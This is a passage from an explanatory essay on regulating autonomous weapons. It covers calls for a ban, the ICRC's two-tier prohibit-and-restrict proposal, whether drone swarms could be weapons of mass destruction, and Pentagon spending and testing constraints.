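The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" and wants a global ban. The moral argument is that a machine should not have the power to kill people, however accurate it is. *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* quotes a joint appeal in which Guterres and the ICRC's president called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross". The practical argument is that it is easier to give up a weapon that nobody relies on yet. States banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in war.

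A general ban on autonomous weapons would be much harder to uphold than the ban on blinding lasers. Autonomy has great military value because a drone that needs no radio link is hard to jam. Inspectors could not tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for human approval before attacking, and a software update could change that overnight. Taken literally, a ban on every weapon that selects its own targets would also cover the systems that shoot down missiles aimed at ships. Supporters can answer that a ban may be worth having even if some states cheat or never join. The ICRC credits the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines with a vast fall in the number of victims, although several military powers never joined.

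The usual proposal, which the ICRC (2026) supports, is a "two-tier" approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the UN and the Red Cross want to prohibit weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons could strike only objects that are military objectives by nature, only where no civilians are present, and within limits on area, duration and number of strikes. A person would have to be able to intervene.

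These limits follow from the commander's problem. In the lorry example, cutting the mission from two hours to five minutes reduced the chance of a false alarm from 91% to 10% with the same software. The ICRC also notes that most armed forces already use such weapons mainly against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians.

The limits would reduce the number of judgements a commander has to make in advance, but would not remove them. A tank remains a military objective by nature while its crew is trying to surrender, and a radar remains one with a family sheltering beside it, so critics can rightly say that the limits are too loose. Critics can also say that the limits are too strict, because an army that moved its troops in civilian lorries would be safe from autonomous weapons, which rewards the side that hides among civilians. This second objection is weaker than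 it seems, because the army's opponent could still attack the lorries with weapons that a person aims.

Some argue that existing law is enough because it already prohibits indiscriminate weapons and disproportionate attacks, whatever technology an army uses. Many states must also review new weapons before adopting them. They add that a treaty written now could define autonomy badly, or ban a future weapon that would harm fewer civilians than a tired soldier would.

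States disagree about what existing law requires. Austria warned in September of a "myriad of national approaches", and under Russia's proposal each state would also choose its own form of human control. States could then disagree about whether the same swarm is lawful or indiscriminate, with no common text to settle the matter. The published recognition rates are too few and too poorly defined to support the claim that autonomous weapons would spare civilians. Better evidence could support the claim for particular weapons in particular places, which is an argument for new rules that require testing.

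The case for limits seems the strongest of the three positions. It deals directly with what a commander can foresee, and much of it matches what armed forces already do. But Russia objects to any new restriction, which rules this position out.

### Could a swarm be a weapon of mass destruction?

Some analysts think the largest swarms belong in a different legal category. The defence analyst Zachary Kallenborn argued in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020) that armed, fully autonomous swarms could count as weapons of mass destruction, because they could cause mass casualties and could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a related argument about scale. An army needs a person for every rifle, and some of those people may refuse an unlawful order. If weapons need no individual operators, a small group could launch as many as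 it can afford.

A UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction in 1948 as atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with comparable destructive effect. Whether a swarm meets that standard depends on its size and use, and one that attacks only a few radars would not. Each small drone does limited damage. Almost any weapon can kill thousands if an army uses enough of them, and artillery has destroyed whole cities without being classed as a weapon of mass destruction. A swarm is also easier to interrupt than a nuclear explosion, since defenders can jam it or shoot down part of it.

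Some of the technology for the worst case is also still missing. Light shows can fly more than 30,000 drones, but the drones follow stored paths. The largest physical swarm in the learned-control experiments had 16 drones. Scale and autonomy have so far been achieved only separately, although nothing in principle prevents someone from combining them.

Labelling swarms weapons of mass destruction would also change less than the term suggests, because no single treaty bans all such weapons. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons each have their own agreements, and swarms would still need one. Russell's point about scale holds despite these objections, and it supports a cap on how many strikes one person can set in motion. The ICRC's proposed limit on the scale of an operation would partly achieve this without the label.

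### Rules and procurement

The Pentagon is trying to move faster on autonomous weapons than the diplomats negotiating rules for them. Its budget request for the 2027 fiscal year includes about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which helps run the Orchestrator competition. Inside Government Contracts, a law-firm blog, reports that the group previously received about $226 million, so the request is roughly 240 times as large. In total, the Pentagon requested nearly $74 billion for drones and defences against them.

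The US military is setting up new commands to use these systems. In April 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told a House committee that the Pentagon would soon announce a command for autonomous warfare. US Southern Command had just created its own, to use drones against drug trafficking and in other regional operations. DefenseScoop reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026) that the Pentagon-wide command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, before the 2028 deadline for the experts in Geneva to finish their text.

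The budget request overstates how quickly swarms will arrive. Nearly all of the group's new money depends on a separate spending bill that Congress may not pass. The group grew out of Replicator, a programme under which the Pentagon promised in 2023 to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years. According to Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), it had delivered hundreds of drones by the deadline in August 2025, most of them a model that costs about $100,000 each. Steckler, a former army aviation officer, also describes swarming in Ukraine as immature and still dependent on at least one pilot.

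Simple weapons can enter service much sooner. A small American company won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 to build a cheap attack drone copied from an Iranian design, and US forces were flying it in combat less than a year later. These drones did not operate as a swarm, but diplomats still can't count on slow procurement to give them time.

Steckler identifies testing as one of eight barriers, but he wants to modernise it rather than remove it. He recommends more investment in test environments and in teams that try to make systems fail, along with clear minimum requirements for systems that have to work together. The Pentagon has moved partly in the other direction. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing cut to about half its size. The Pentagon has also lost about 8% of its civilian staff and abolished its slow process for setting requirements.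 Steckler warns that abolishing this process could leave companies unsure what to build.

Some of the delay comes from the number of test flights needed. To show with 95% confidence that a swarm makes a serious error in fewer than one flight in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 flights without one. At ten flights a day, that takes ten months. Steckler notes that AI changes every few weeks, so the software could be out of date long before the tests end. Under Directive 3000.09, a changed system may need testing again. Simulation can shorten the process, but only to the extent that the simulator matches the place where the swarm will fly. The alternative is to allow the swarm to do less, over a smaller area and for a shorter time, until the evidence supports wider use.
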